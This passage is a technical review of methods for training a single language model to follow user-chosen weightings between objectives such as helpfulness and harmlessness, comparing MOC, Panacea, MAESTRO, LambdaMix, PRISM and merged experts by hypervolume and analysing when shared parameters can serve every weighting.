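A language model that was simply shown the weights and trained on the weighted sum lost over 40% of the hypervolume and often put the results in the wrong order. This counts against the simplest form of the argument, which holds that this training is enough.

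In the main comparison, which used Llama 2 7B, MOC had a hypervolume of 10.2 on harmlessness and helpfulness, ahead of Rewards-in-Context at 9.3, MORLHF at 9.0 and Rewarded Soups at 8.9. Its lead was much larger on humour and helpfulness, where it scored 14.2 and MORLHF, the next best, scored 6.8. The comparison slightly understates MORLHF's hypervolume because MORLHF had only five policies, while the other methods produced results at eleven weightings.

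MOC trains on a fixed grid of eleven weightings, so He and colleagues also tested it at random weightings between them. On harmlessness and helpfulness, its hypervolume ranged from 13.3 to 15.6 over four sets of new weightings, compared with 9.3 to 10.4 for Rewards-in-Context. These figures are larger than the earlier ones because the reference point is different. MOC therefore also worked between the weightings it was trained on, at least when those were 0.1 apart and there were only two objectives.

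### The weighting inside an adapter

Zhong and colleagues leave the prompt alone and put the weighting into the model's parameters. Their method, Panacea, uses an adapter in the form of a singular value decomposition. For two objectives, an adapted layer is

W = W₀ + Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ + s(w₁ a₁b₁ᵀ + w₂ a₂b₂ᵀ).

The first sum has eight terms, which are the same for every user. Each of the last two terms belongs to one objective, and the user's weight for that objective sets its strength. Training adjusts all the columns and rows, the eight shared strengths σ_k and the scale s. If s is 0.01, a user with weights (0.8, 0.2) gets strengths of 0.008 and 0.002. Each layer learns its own scale because the shared strengths are often between 0.00001 and 0.01, and unscaled weights would be much larger than that. When the researchers fixed the scale in advance, the front became much worse at every value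 they tried.

The last part of the formula mixes one small adapter for each objective in proportion to the weights, much like parameter averaging, but Panacea trains the adapters together. At every step, the developer draws a weighting, inserts it into all the layers and optimises the scalarised score of the combined model. The adapters therefore learn to work as a mixture, unlike the experts in Rewarded Soups.

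Zhong and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this recovers the whole Pareto front. It makes two assumptions:

- With one shared set of parameters, the model can reach the highest possible scalarised score at every weighting.
- At any fixed weighting, the model can represent every possible probability distribution over responses.

Under these assumptions, maximising the average objective recovers the full front for almost every weighting, with either a weighted sum or Tchebycheff scalarisation.

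The first assumption is that some set of parameters is optimal for the weighted sum at every weighting. This set therefore also gives the highest possible average over the weightings. Any other set with the same average can fall short only at weightings with a total probability of zero, since a shortfall anywhere else would lower the average. The second assumption is that the achievable scores form a convex set, which means that the optimal policies for the weighted sum cover the front.

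The paper describes the first assumption as easy to satisfy, but the main question is whether that assumption holds, that is, whether one set of parameters can be optimal at every weighting. People prefer separate experts because they doubt it can. The theorem shows that the average objective is a sensible target if such a set of parameters exists.

The experiments are more relevant to that doubt. On helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama 1 7B, Panacea produced a better front than eleven policies trained separately for the same weightings. Zhong and colleagues suggest that what the model learned for one weighting helped at others. Panacea's hypervolume was 915 with Llama 1 7B, against 517 for Rewarded Soups, and 840 against 519 with Llama 2 7B.

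Panacea was also trained on up to ten objectives, including being humorous, philosophical, concise and formal. With ten, its hypervolume was 0.12, compared with 0.01 for Rewarded Soups. Hypervolume multiplies across objectives, so an improvement of roughly 30% on each of the ten is enough to produce this twelvefold difference. These models also learned by imitating example responses, and the scores measured how well they predicted similar examples. The experiment shows that the method can handle many weights at once, but doesn't test reinforcement learning with ten conflicting rewards.

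### A hypernetwork

A hypernetwork is usually a network that produces the parameters of another network. Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *HyperDPO*, use the term more loosely, for a model whose output depends on the weighting as well as the prompt. They draw weightings from a Dirichlet distribution and minimise the average of

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + λG_w,

where L_i is a loss for objective i, which equals the DPO loss when the data consist of pairs. The term G_w depends on the angle between the list of weights and the list of losses. It has a similar purpose to MOC's penalty, which is to keep the results in the part of the front that corresponds to the weighting. Each training step draws one weighting and takes one gradient step.

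Ren and colleagues give a language model the weighting by placing trainable vectors before the prompt and using the weights to set a mask over them. This can pass on exact weights without changing the model's architecture.

HyperDPO also lets the developer change the strength of the KL penalty after training. By the closed form for the best policy, log π equals log π_ref + r/β plus a constant. Multiplying β by c therefore gives

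log π_new = (1 − 1/c) log π_ref + (1/c) log π + constant.

With c = 2, the new model is halfway between the starting model and the trained one on a logarithmic scale. A user can then choose how far to depart from the starting model, as well as how to balance the objectives. Ren and colleagues report that their method produces more complete fronts than existing methods, both for ranking search results and for aligning language models. Their baselines include MODPO and merged DPO experts.

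### Which weightings to train on

Most of these methods fix the sampling distribution before training starts, and a poor choice can ruin the front. Gupta and colleagues varied the distribution's concentration and found opposite problems on two tasks. For helpfulness and harmlessness, low concentrations produced a model that gave either helpful or harmless responses, with nothing in between, while higher ones made it easier to steer. For summaries, high concentrations shrank the front towards a single point. The best values were 1.0 for the first task and 0.7 for the second.

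Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal between two pairs of assistant objectives. With a concentration of 5, which rarely samples extreme weightings, the model still produced a good front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the front for humour and helpfulness collapsed. A concentration of 0.5 restored it. They add that earlier work on Conditional Language Policy, which trains separate adapters together, also found prompt-conditioned models sensitive to this choice.

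One possible explanation is how often the objectives disagree. Lee and colleagues found that the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked only 26% of response pairs in the same order, compared with 38% for humour and helpfulness and 44% for the two summary objectives. When the objectives disagree on most pairs, a small change in the weights often changes which response is better, so the model can learn to use the weights from examples with weights near the middle of the range. When the objectives agree more often, the best response is more likely to stay the same throughout the middle, and the model may learn to ignore the weights unless it trains on more extreme ones. This explanation fits the results of both papers, although neither tests it directly.

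A developer can try several concentrations and keep the best, as Gupta and colleagues did. But each attempt takes a full training run, and with more objectives there are more concentrations to choose.

### MAESTRO

Lee and colleagues let the sampling distribution change during training. Their method, MAESTRO, treats training as a game between the model and an adversary that picks the weightings:

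maximise over θ the minimum over α of E[J_w(π_θ)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

The adversary looks for the distribution of weightings on which the current model scores worst, and the model trains on samples from it. If the adversary could choose a single weighting, training would focus on that point and jump whenever a different one became the worst. Using a Dirichlet distribution with limited concentration parameters keeps the samples spread over a region. Lee and colleagues keep each parameter between 0.001 and 100 and start them all at 1.

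The model receives the weighting as a line in the prompt, followed by a short description of each objective. Each iteration has two stages.

In the adversary's stage, the algorithm draws eight prompts, gives each a weighting from the current distribution and generates responses. It converts every reward into a number between 0 and 1 that shows how the response compares with the other seven on that objective. This stops an objective from dominating just because its reward model uses larger numbers. The weighted sum of these numbers is the response's result, R_j. For each objective i, the algorithm computes

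g_i = average over j of (R_j − R̄)(log w_ji − E[log w_i]),

where R̄ is the average result, w_ji is the weight that response j had on objective i, and E[log w_i] is the expected value under the current distribution. It then updates the concentration:

α_i ← α_i · exp(−η g_i), with η = 0.1 for two objectives.

If responses do well when objective i has a large weight, g_i is positive and α_i falls, which makes such weightings rarer. Multiplying by an exponential keeps the concentrations positive.

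Suppose α = (1, 1) and the batch has only three weightings, (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), with results of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. The middle weighting has the worst result. Both values of g are about −0.034, so both concentrations rise by about 0.3%, which moves the sampling slightly towards the middle. If the results are instead 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, the weighting (0.9, 0.1) is worst. Then α₁ rises by about 0.9% and α₂ falls by about 1.3%, so more of the next weightings favour the first objective. The distribution changes gradually over many updates.

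In the policy stage, the algorithm draws 64 prompts with weightings from the updated distribution. It trains the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. For each objective, a small extra layer predicts the score that a response will get. The advantage is the actual score minus the predicted score. The algorithm adds up the advantages, each multiplied by the user's weight for that objective, and makes responses with a positive total more likely. This stage uses the original rewards and a KL penalty.

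Lee and colleagues call the adversary's update a heuristic, because comparing responses within a batch doesn't give the exact gradient of the max-min objective. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a weighting is poorly trained. Suppose the best policies score (9, 2), (7, 7) and (3, 9). A user with weights (1, 0) can get at most 9 points, while a user with weights (0.5, 0.5) can get at most 7. An adversary that selects weightings with low scores will keep selecting ones near the middle, even if the model can't improve there.

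The researchers say that the adversary concentrates on the interior of the weighting space, where scores are lowest. This is puzzling because a fixed distribution centred on the middle collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO may avoid the collapse because it starts with uniform sampling and narrows gradually, so the model learns to use the weights before the extreme ones become rare. The paper doesn't show how the concentrations changed during training, so it is hard to tell whether the benefit comes from tracking the worst-served weightings or from the gradual narrowing.

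### Results

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B. The table gives average results over five training runs on the BeaverTails dataset. "Worst" is a method's lowest weighted score across the eleven weightings.

| Method | Harmless and helpful: hypervolume | Worst | Humorous and helpful: hypervolume | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.024 | 4.55 | −0.049 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.315 | 4.46 | 0.196 |
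| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.293 | 5.54 | 0.349 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.407 | 6.98 | 0.665 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.760 | 8.87 | 1.084 |

MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume is several times larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.22 on the first pair and 0.28 on the second. The worst-served weighting also improved a great deal, as expected from a method that trains on low-scoring weightings.

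The other two conditioned models did worse than Bone Soups on every measure in the table and had lower hypervolumes than even Rewarded Soups, so the results don't show that conditioning is better in general. Panacea's low ranking is especially surprising because Zhong and colleagues had found it well ahead of Rewarded Soups. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea, and they didn't include HoE or MOC in the comparison.

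To isolate the effect of the adversary, they also trained MAESTRO with fixed concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5 on another dataset, HH-RLHF. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the adversary produced a front as wide as the best fixed concentration did, with moderately better trade-offs along it. For humour and helpfulness, its advantage was much larger. No fixed concentration was best for both pairs of objectives.

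On the plotted fronts, MAESTRO matches or exceeds eleven MORLHF policies, each trained for one of the tested weightings. It also took less training than any other method in the study. However, the tables of five-run averages leave out MORLHF. The plots are good evidence that one model can come close to separate policies on these tasks, but they don't show how large the difference is or how much it varies between runs.

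On summaries, most of the advantage disappeared. MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.48 and Bone Soups' was 1.47, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. MAESTRO came third on the average weighted score, with 0.60 against 0.67 for Panacea and 0.65 for Bone Soups. Its lowest score on any weighting was −0.28, compared with −0.18 for Bone Soups.

The two summary objectives barely conflict, so the adversary has little to exploit. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting. Even the separate MORLHF policies differed only slightly from one another.

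### Objectives the model hasn't trained on

A conditioned model that learns to follow stated weights in general should be able to handle new objectives when a developer changes the prompt. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and prompted it to balance humour and helpfulness instead, then did the reverse. In both cases, they changed only the text before the question.

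The trained model covered most of a front on the new pair. With the same prompts, its scores spanned a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's. The starting model barely responded to the weights, which weakens the claim that a language model can already read a stated preference. It may interpret the words correctly, but percentages have little effect on its answers without training.

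The test is easier than it sounds because both pairs include helpfulness, so only one objective was new each time. The prompt also describes humour as brief and casual, and helpfulness as thorough and detailed, so a model could produce part of the front by varying the length and tone of its answers. A pair that shares no objective with the training pair would be a harder test. Still, changing the prompt's wording was enough to get a usable but incomplete front, whereas adding an objective to Rewarded Soups requires training another expert.

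## Separate adapters trained together

Some methods fall between merging finished experts and conditioning a single model. They keep separate parameters for each objective, mix them in the proportions the user wants, and train the mixture. Panacea does this with one very small adapter per objective. Others give each objective a full adapter or its own copy of the model's layers.

The two invented rewards from Bone Soups show how joint training can help. Suppose training rotates evenly through the weightings (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and at each one adjusts both experts to raise their mixture's weighted reward. The experts settle at (1, 0.58) and (3, −1.11) instead of (1, 1) and (3, −1). The table shows how far the mixtures fall short of the best achievable weighted reward.

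| Weighting | Experts averaged after training | Experts trained together |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.04 |

The mixtures still lie on a straight line between two points, so they can't follow the curved path of the optima. Joint training moves the line closer to the optimum in the middle but gives users at the ends somewhat worse results.

### Conditional Language Policy

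Wang, Kidambi and colleagues proposed this approach for language models in 2024, in *Conditional Language Policy* (CLP). The developer chooses part of the model, such as the attention layers, and keeps a separate copy of it for each objective, while all objectives share the rest. Each training step samples a weight for each objective, averages the copies using those weights, generates responses with the averaged model and updates the copies using the weighted reward.

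CLP also has a variant that puts the weighting in the prompt. In experiments on two summarisation datasets, mixing parameters gave users a wider range of trade-offs than prompting did. These experiments are old and used small models, and a current model may make better use of a written weighting.

A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let users choose a risk level instead of a weighting. At a level of 0.1, training raises the average score of the worst tenth of responses. A small gate turns the level into coefficients for several sets of parameters, and training adjusts the gate and the sets together. This method controlled risk more reliably than stating the level in the prompt. However, the main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters, which may follow written instructions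 poorly.

### Pareto low-rank adapters

Copies of whole layers take up a lot of memory. Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024), in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, replace them with one LoRA adapter per task. In their method, PaLoRA, each layer is

W = W₀ + (α/r)(w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + …),

where r is the rank and α is a constant that sets the adapters' overall strength. The same weights multiply the tasks' losses. Unlike ordinary LoRA, PaLoRA normally trains W₀ as well. W₀ takes part in full at every weighting, so it can learn what all the tasks need, while each adapter learns mostly from weightings that favour its own task.

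PaLoRA also replaces random sampling of weightings with a fixed schedule. Dimitriadis and colleagues argue that a run of random weightings favouring one task neglects the other, while a jump from one extreme to the other changes the model abruptly. They therefore use several evenly spaced weightings at once for each batch of data. These weightings all start equal and spread outwards during training, because every weight is raised to a power that grows from zero and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. For example, (0.9, 0.1) starts as (0.5, 0.5), becomes (0.75, 0.25) when the power is 0.5, and reaches (0.9, 0.1) when it is 1.

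The experiments were on images and robotics. On CityScapes, a set of street scenes, networks had to label the objects in a picture and estimate how far away they were. PaLoRA scored 71.1 on labelling, with a depth error of 0.0140. COSMOS, which gives the network the weighting as an extra input, scored 69.8, with a depth error almost four times as large, at 0.0539. PaMaL scored 70.4, with a depth error of 0.0141, but it keeps a full copy of the network for each task, which doubled the number of parameters. PaLoRA added only 4.2%.

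To test whether the adapters had specialised, the researchers trained a network to read two digits in one image and tried weightings that no user would choose. At (−1, 1), which subtracts the first adapter, the network became much worse at reading the first digit, while its reading of the second worsened less. At (0, 0), which removes both adapters, the shared network was poor at telling digits apart. The adapters therefore held information about their own tasks, but the shared network depended on them.

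PaLoRA's results don't show how well joint training handles objectives that contradict each other. The tasks of labelling a street scene and estimating its depth compete for a network's capacity, but a good enough network can do both. By contrast, no response to a request for dangerous instructions is both fully helpful and fully harmless.

### LambdaMix

Karouzos and Aletras use PaLoRA's formula for reinforcement learning on language models, but freeze W₀ and train only the adapters. Each of the 500 updates in LambdaMix works as follows:

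1. Choose a weighting and mix the adapters in those proportions.
2. Use the mixed model to generate eight responses to each of eight prompts.
3. Score every response on every objective.
4. For each prompt and objective, subtract the mean of the eight scores and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Add up each response's standardised scores, multiplied by the same weighting, and standardise the totals across all 64 responses.
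6. Make responses with positive totals more likely, subject to a KL penalty.

Step 6 uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Steps 4 and 5 come from a GRPO variant called GDPO.

Standardising the rewards stops one with a large scale from dominating the weighted sum. Suppose three responses score 0, 10 and 20 on helpfulness and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on harmlessness, and the weighting is (0.2, 0.8). The raw weighted sums are 0.72, 2.4 and 4.08, so the least harmless response scores highest although harmlessness has 80% of the weight. After standardising, the helpfulness scores are −1, 0 and 1, the harmlessness scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the weighted sums are 0.6, 0 and −0.6, so the most harmless response scores highest.

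The weightings come from a simplified version of PaLoRA's schedule. Training cycles through (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random weighting, all pulled towards the middle at first. With the published settings, this pull fades quickly, and the weighting that ends at (1, 0) reaches (0.92, 0.08) after 20 updates and (0.998, 0.002) after 50. For most of training, half the updates use weightings at the ends of the front and a quarter use the exact middle. The random weighting also drifts towards an end. LambdaMix therefore trains on far fewer distinct weightings than MAESTRO does, and most of the eleven test weightings lie between the ones it trains on.

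When a user picks a weighting, LambdaMix has the same form as an average of two single-objective experts, but its adapters, like Panacea's, were trained as a mixture. If the two adapters combine badly at (0.5, 0.5), the mixture's responses get low scores and training corrects both.

### Results on four models

Karouzos and Aletras tested three tasks with two objectives each:

- **Safety:** answering prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset helpfully and harmlessly.
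- **Maths:** solving GSM8K problems correctly while following two instructions, such as using at most 40 words.
- **Rewriting:** keeping the wording of an online comment while removing clues about the writer's age, job or other attributes.

The paper compares LambdaMix with methods from every other approach, adapting them to GRPO where needed. The table gives hypervolumes. "Averaged experts" are plain averages of two single-objective adapters, and "separate policies" is the better of two sets of five policies, with each policy trained for one weighting.

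| Task and model | LambdaMix | Weighting in prompt | Averaged experts | HoE | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.624 | 0.784 | 0.471 |
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| Safety, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.743 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Safety, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.748 | 0.766 | 0.752 |
| Maths, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.404 | 0.414 | 0.558 | 0.450 |
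| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.593 | 0.581 | 0.593 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.685 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| Maths, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.572 | 0.796 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.332 | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.426 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.353 | 0.360 | 0.368 | 0.441 |

LambdaMix ranked first on both the safety and maths tasks with all three Qwen models. It also beat four more elaborate ways of merging the same two experts on both tasks, with all four models. On safety with Qwen3.5-9B, its equal-weслight setting scored 5.59 on helpfulness and 8.49 on harmlessness, higher on both than any of the ten separate policies. LambdaMix used two adapters, while each of those policies used one.

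Changing the weighting also had more effect with LambdaMix. On the same model, its average scores varied by 1.93 points on helpfulness and 1.98 on harmlessness across the eleven weightings, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 when the weighting was given in the prompt. With all the weight on harmlessness, LambdaMix declined a question about manipulation techniques in marketing and offered ethical strategies instead. At equal weights, it explained how claims of scarcity work and warned against fake countdown timers.

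On maths with Qwen3.6-27B, moving the weight from instructions to correctness raised accuracy from 47% to 95% and lowered compliance from 98% to 75%. Accuracy never fell and compliance never rose at any step. Part of the accuracy gain comes from formatting rather than mathematical ability, because a correct answer counts only if it appears between special answer tags. One of the possible instructions is to format the whole response as a JSON object, and a model following it may solve the problem but get no credit because it leaves out the tags.

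HoE did better than LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B in both tasks. It also covered a wider range, with helpfulness varying by 6.1 points compared with LambdaMix's 3.7. Olmo had the lowest starting scores of the four models, so HoE's two extra training stages may have mattered more there. The low figure for separate policies on safety is suspicious. The two ends of the averaged front should be two of those policies, but helpfulness varies by 2.95 points between these ends and by only about 0.5 among the five policies trained with the same algorithm.

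On the rewriting task with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored below the averaged experts, HoE and the separate policies. Leaving out step 4 raised LambdaMix's hypervolume to 0.438, just above HoE, and to 0.455 on the larger model. The lead over HoE is about what one more successful rewrite would add, since the test has only 111 comments.

Standardising may hurt here because it magnifies small differences. If eight rewrites keep between 90% and 92% of the original wording, that gap can count for as much as the difference between hiding someone's job and revealing it. Karouzos and Aletras suggest a similar explanation for the maths task, where standardising helped two models and hurt the other two. On safety, where the reward models have no common scale, standardising helped all four.

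### Why both weightings have to vary

To separate the effects of varying the adapter mixture from those of varying the reward weights, the researchers trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B with one or both fixed at (0.5, 0.5) and everything else unchanged. They tested every version at the usual eleven mixtures.

| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
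| Mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Varying only one was no better than varying neither. A rough calculation shows why. Let g₁ and g₂ be the changes to the model that would raise helpfulness and harmlessness, respectively. Updating on the reward with weights w₁ and w₂ pushes the model in the direction w₁g₁ + w₂g₂. Each adapter receives this push in proportion to its share of the mixture, because its effect on the model is multiplied by that share.

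Over one cycle of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), the helpfulness adapter receives

g₁ + 0.5(0.5g₁ + 0.5g₂) + 0 = 1.25g₁ + 0.25g₂,

and the harmlessness adapter receives 0.25g₁ + 1.25g₂. The adapters become different, so changing the mixture changes the model. If the reward weights stay at (0.5, 0.5), both adapters receive 0.75g₁ + 0.75g₂. The same happens if only the mixture stays fixed, or if both do. Mixing two adapters that have learned the same thing gives the same model in any proportion. This ignores how g₁ and g₂ change during training and how the optimiser rescales updates, but it fits the narrow ranges in the table.

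The calculation also shows that the adapters share some of what they learn. Both receive 0.25g₁ + 0.25g₂, and since the weights sum to 1, this common part is applied in full at every weighting. LambdaMix can therefore store general improvements in its adapters, whereas PaLoRA can store them in W₀.

Steering explains only part of LambdaMix's lead. The version with nothing varied, which was trained only for equal weights, had a hypervolume of 0.820 even though changing its mixture did almost nothing. The best rival had 0.776, so this version accounts for nearly half of LambdaMix's lead over that rival. Its eleven results are so close together that each must cover an area of at least 0.80 by itself, while LambdaMix's setting for equal weights covers 0.79. Training only for equal weights therefore seems to have worked slightly better at that point, and LambdaMix's larger hypervolume comes from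 the rest of the front.

Steering mattered more on maths, where LambdaMix's hypervolume was 0.81, compared with 0.66 when only the mixture varied and 0.63 when only the reward weights varied.

### Mixing predictions during training

MOD multiplies the predictions of experts that trained separately. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train such a combination as a whole. They argue that adding rewards together before an update makes conflicting objectives compete within it, which leaves the model worse at each one. Their method, PRISM, instead trains a positive branch for each reward and one negative branch for failures of every kind. It combines them as

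π ∝ π₁^(a₁) · π₂^(a₂) · … / π₋^γ,

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights of the positive branches, γ is the weight of the negative branch π₋, and a₁ + a₂ + … − γ = 1. The derivation follows the one for MOD, with a penalty added to the weighted reward for responses that do badly on any objective. In practice, the model adds up the branches' scores for each possible next token, multiplied by their weights, and subtracts the negative branch's.

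The negative branch trains on a combined score that falls sharply if any one reward is low. PRISM converts each of a response's rewards to a number between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, so a response that fails on one objective scores lower than one that is mediocre on both. The branch learns to produce low-scoring responses, and dividing by its predictions makes them less likely. With γ = 0.05, the effect is mild. If the negative branch is six times as likely to choose a bad token as a good one, dividing raises the odds of the good token by about 9%.

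The branches share one language model, so they are less separate than they appear in the formula. Each branch has only its own prefix, a short list of trainable vectors in the input. The negative branch updates only its prefix, but every positive branch also updates the shared model, so conflicting rewards can still pull the same parameters in opposite directions.

An experiment on tool use, where a model has to call the right function with the right arguments, measured how much each part of PRISM contributes. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, in percent, on two measures. The strict one requires every detail of the call to match, and the other doesn't count errors in the surrounding format.

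| Version | Correct format | Strict accuracy | Accuracy ignoring format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 95.2 | 36.2 | 53.5 |
| One positive branch for all rewards | 94.0 | 34.4 | 52.6 |
| No negative branch | 94.9 | 34.8 | 52.8 |
| Responses from separate branches | 94.8 | 34.6 | 52.5 |

Each change lowered performance by 0.3 to 1.9 points. The last row is the most relevant to joint training. When each branch trained on its own responses instead of the combination's, the combination did worse. This agrees with LambdaMix's premise that parts should train on what they produce together, although the effect is small.

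PRISM's largest reported gains were on science questions, where models were rewarded for correct answers and for using the required format. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, it scored 62.7 overall, compared with 45.0 for the best rival. Most of that lead came from format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, PRISM used the right format 81% of the time, compared with 28% for the best rival, but its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 33% compared with 31%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liang and colleagues report a lead of 8.0 points, which seems to be inflated by an arithmetic error. PRISM's three GPQA scores average 47.6, not the 58.5 in the results table, and correcting this reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, the lead was 0.6 points.

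PRISM scored slightly higher than its rivals on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the researchers tested only one balance between the two. They tested steering on tool use, with three settings that each gave one branch a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25. Each setting scored highest on the objective it favored, with 31.5% strict accuracy when correctness had the most weight and 98.1% correct format when format did. Both figures are close to PRISM's main results on the same questions, which were 31.1% and 99.3%.

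In Karouzos and Aletras's comparison, changing the weighting barely affected PRISM's results. On safety with Qwen3.5-9B, its scores varied by less than 0.1 points on either objective, and its hypervolume was 0.696, compared with 0.685 for the untrained base model. Their version may not have trained the prefixes enough. At the learning rate they list, 500 updates would move each number in a prefix by roughly 0.0005 at most, so the branches would have little chance to diverge. PRISM also trains with a single weighting set by hand, so its branches learn to work together at that balance but get no training at the others users can choose.

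## Can one set of parameters serve every weighting?

Supporters of conditioned models and supporters of separate experts disagree first about how much users lose by sharing parameters. To define this loss, suppose a developer could train a model for as long as they liked on a single weighting w, and let V*(w) be the highest weighted score it could reach. The sharing gap of a conditioned model π_θ is its largest shortfall from this standard at any weighting:

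gap(θ) = max over w of [V*(w) − J_w(π_θ)].

One model can serve everyone if some θ has a gap close to zero, but if every θ has a large gap, some users will do better with their own parameters whichever θ is chosen.

### What MAESTRO's first proposition assumes

Lee and colleagues support MAESTRO by proving that if one conditioned model is within ε of V*(w) at every weighting, it is also within ε of the best achievable worst case. At each weighting, no other model can score above V*(w), so none can beat the conditioned model by more than ε. The same bound holds for averages over any distribution of weightings, and therefore for the lowest average that the adversary can find.

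The proposition assumes what is in dispute, and its proof gives no reason to think that ε is small. Zhong and colleagues' theorem for Panacea makes the same assumption with ε = 0.

The converse doesn't hold, as Lee and colleagues point out. With the three invented policies that score (9, 2), (7, 7) and (3, 9), a model that ignores the weighting and always behaves like the second scores 7 at every weighting. No model can have a better worst case, because none of these policies scores above 7 at (0.5, 0.5). Yet a user at (1, 0) gets 7 instead of 9, so the sharing gap is 2. Training for the worst case therefore doesn't necessarily close the gap. To close it, the adversary would have to pick the weighting with the largest shortfall instead of the lowest score, and it would need to know V*(w).

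Nobody can compute V*(w) for a language model, but separately trained policies can be used to estimate it from below. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing MAESTRO with the MORLHF policy at each tested weighting and taking the largest difference. Apart from noise, MAESTRO's true gap must be at least this large, since a MORLHF policy may fall short of V*(w) and the worst weighting may lie between the tested ones. But we can learn little from this about the best possible conditioned model, because a large difference could just mean that training went badly.

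Noise also pushes the estimate up. Even if there were no real difference at any of eleven weightings, the largest measured difference would average about 1.6 standard deviations, assuming independent, normally distributed measurement errors. A useful measurement therefore needs several training runs at each weighting. Lee and colleagues give no figure for the gap.

### Where each approach loses

A shortfall can have several causes, and each has a different remedy.

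| Approach | Source of loss | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned model | Too little capacity for all weightings | More trainable parameters |
| Conditioned model | Neglected weightings | A different sampling distribution |
| Conditioned model | Few updates for each weighting | Longer training |
| Conditioned model | An effectively stronger KL penalty | A smaller β |
| Set of experts | Gaps between experts | More experts |
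| Set of experts | Bad combination | Training after merging, or joint training |
| Set of experts | Routing errors | A better rule or router |

Of the four losses in a conditioned model, only the loss from limited capacity is due to sharing parameters. A developer can reduce the other three without using separate parameters.

The number of updates matters because MAESTRO's whole training run is about as long as the run for a single MORLHF policy, but its updates have to cover the whole range of weightings instead of just one. Some updates probably help at every weighting, which makes this disadvantage smaller.

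For a set of experts, the loss from gaps depends on how quickly the best policy changes along the front. Suppose a user at w gets the policy trained for a nearby weighting w′, and let J(w) be the list of scores of the best policy for w. The user loses at most

(w − w′) · (J(w) − J(w′)),

because no policy has a higher weighted sum at w′ than the one trained for it. If the scores change smoothly, halving the distance roughly halves both factors, so the bound falls to about a quarter. On the earlier example front, where the second score is 1 minus the square of the first, a user who weights the objectives equally loses 0.031 with the policy for (0.6, 0.4) but only 0.006 with the policy for (0.55, 0.45).

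Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove a smoothness result for problems small enough to write out as a table of states and actions. They use smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation and assume, roughly, that the weightings stay away from the edges of the weighting space. Each weighting then has exactly one best combination of scores, which moves by at most a constant times the change in the weighting. So a few well-placed experts can cover nearby weightings, and a conditioned model has a smooth relationship between weightings and scores to learn. But the result applies only to scores, and two policies with similar scores can have very different parameters.

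Combining experts badly can do much more harm than a gap in coverage. In the Bone Soups example, the average of two perfect experts falls 0.90 short in the middle of the front, even though the experts satisfy linear mode connectivity. Routing errors add to this loss, for example when HoE's distance rule picks experts whose weightings don't surround the user's.

### How an average neglects a region

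Suppose 10% of the sampled weightings are hard to serve, and a developer has to choose between two conditioned models.

| Model | Score on the easy 90% | Score on the hard 10% | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.5 |

Training on the average favours the first model, while training for the worst case favours the second. Lee and colleagues state the general result as a lemma. If the hard region has probability p, and the first model does better than the second by Δ on the easy region and worse by Δ on the hard one, the average favours the first by (1 − 2p)Δ. Here p = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, so the advantage is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If a developer keeps the average objective, the second model comes out ahead only when more than half of all weightings come from the hard region.

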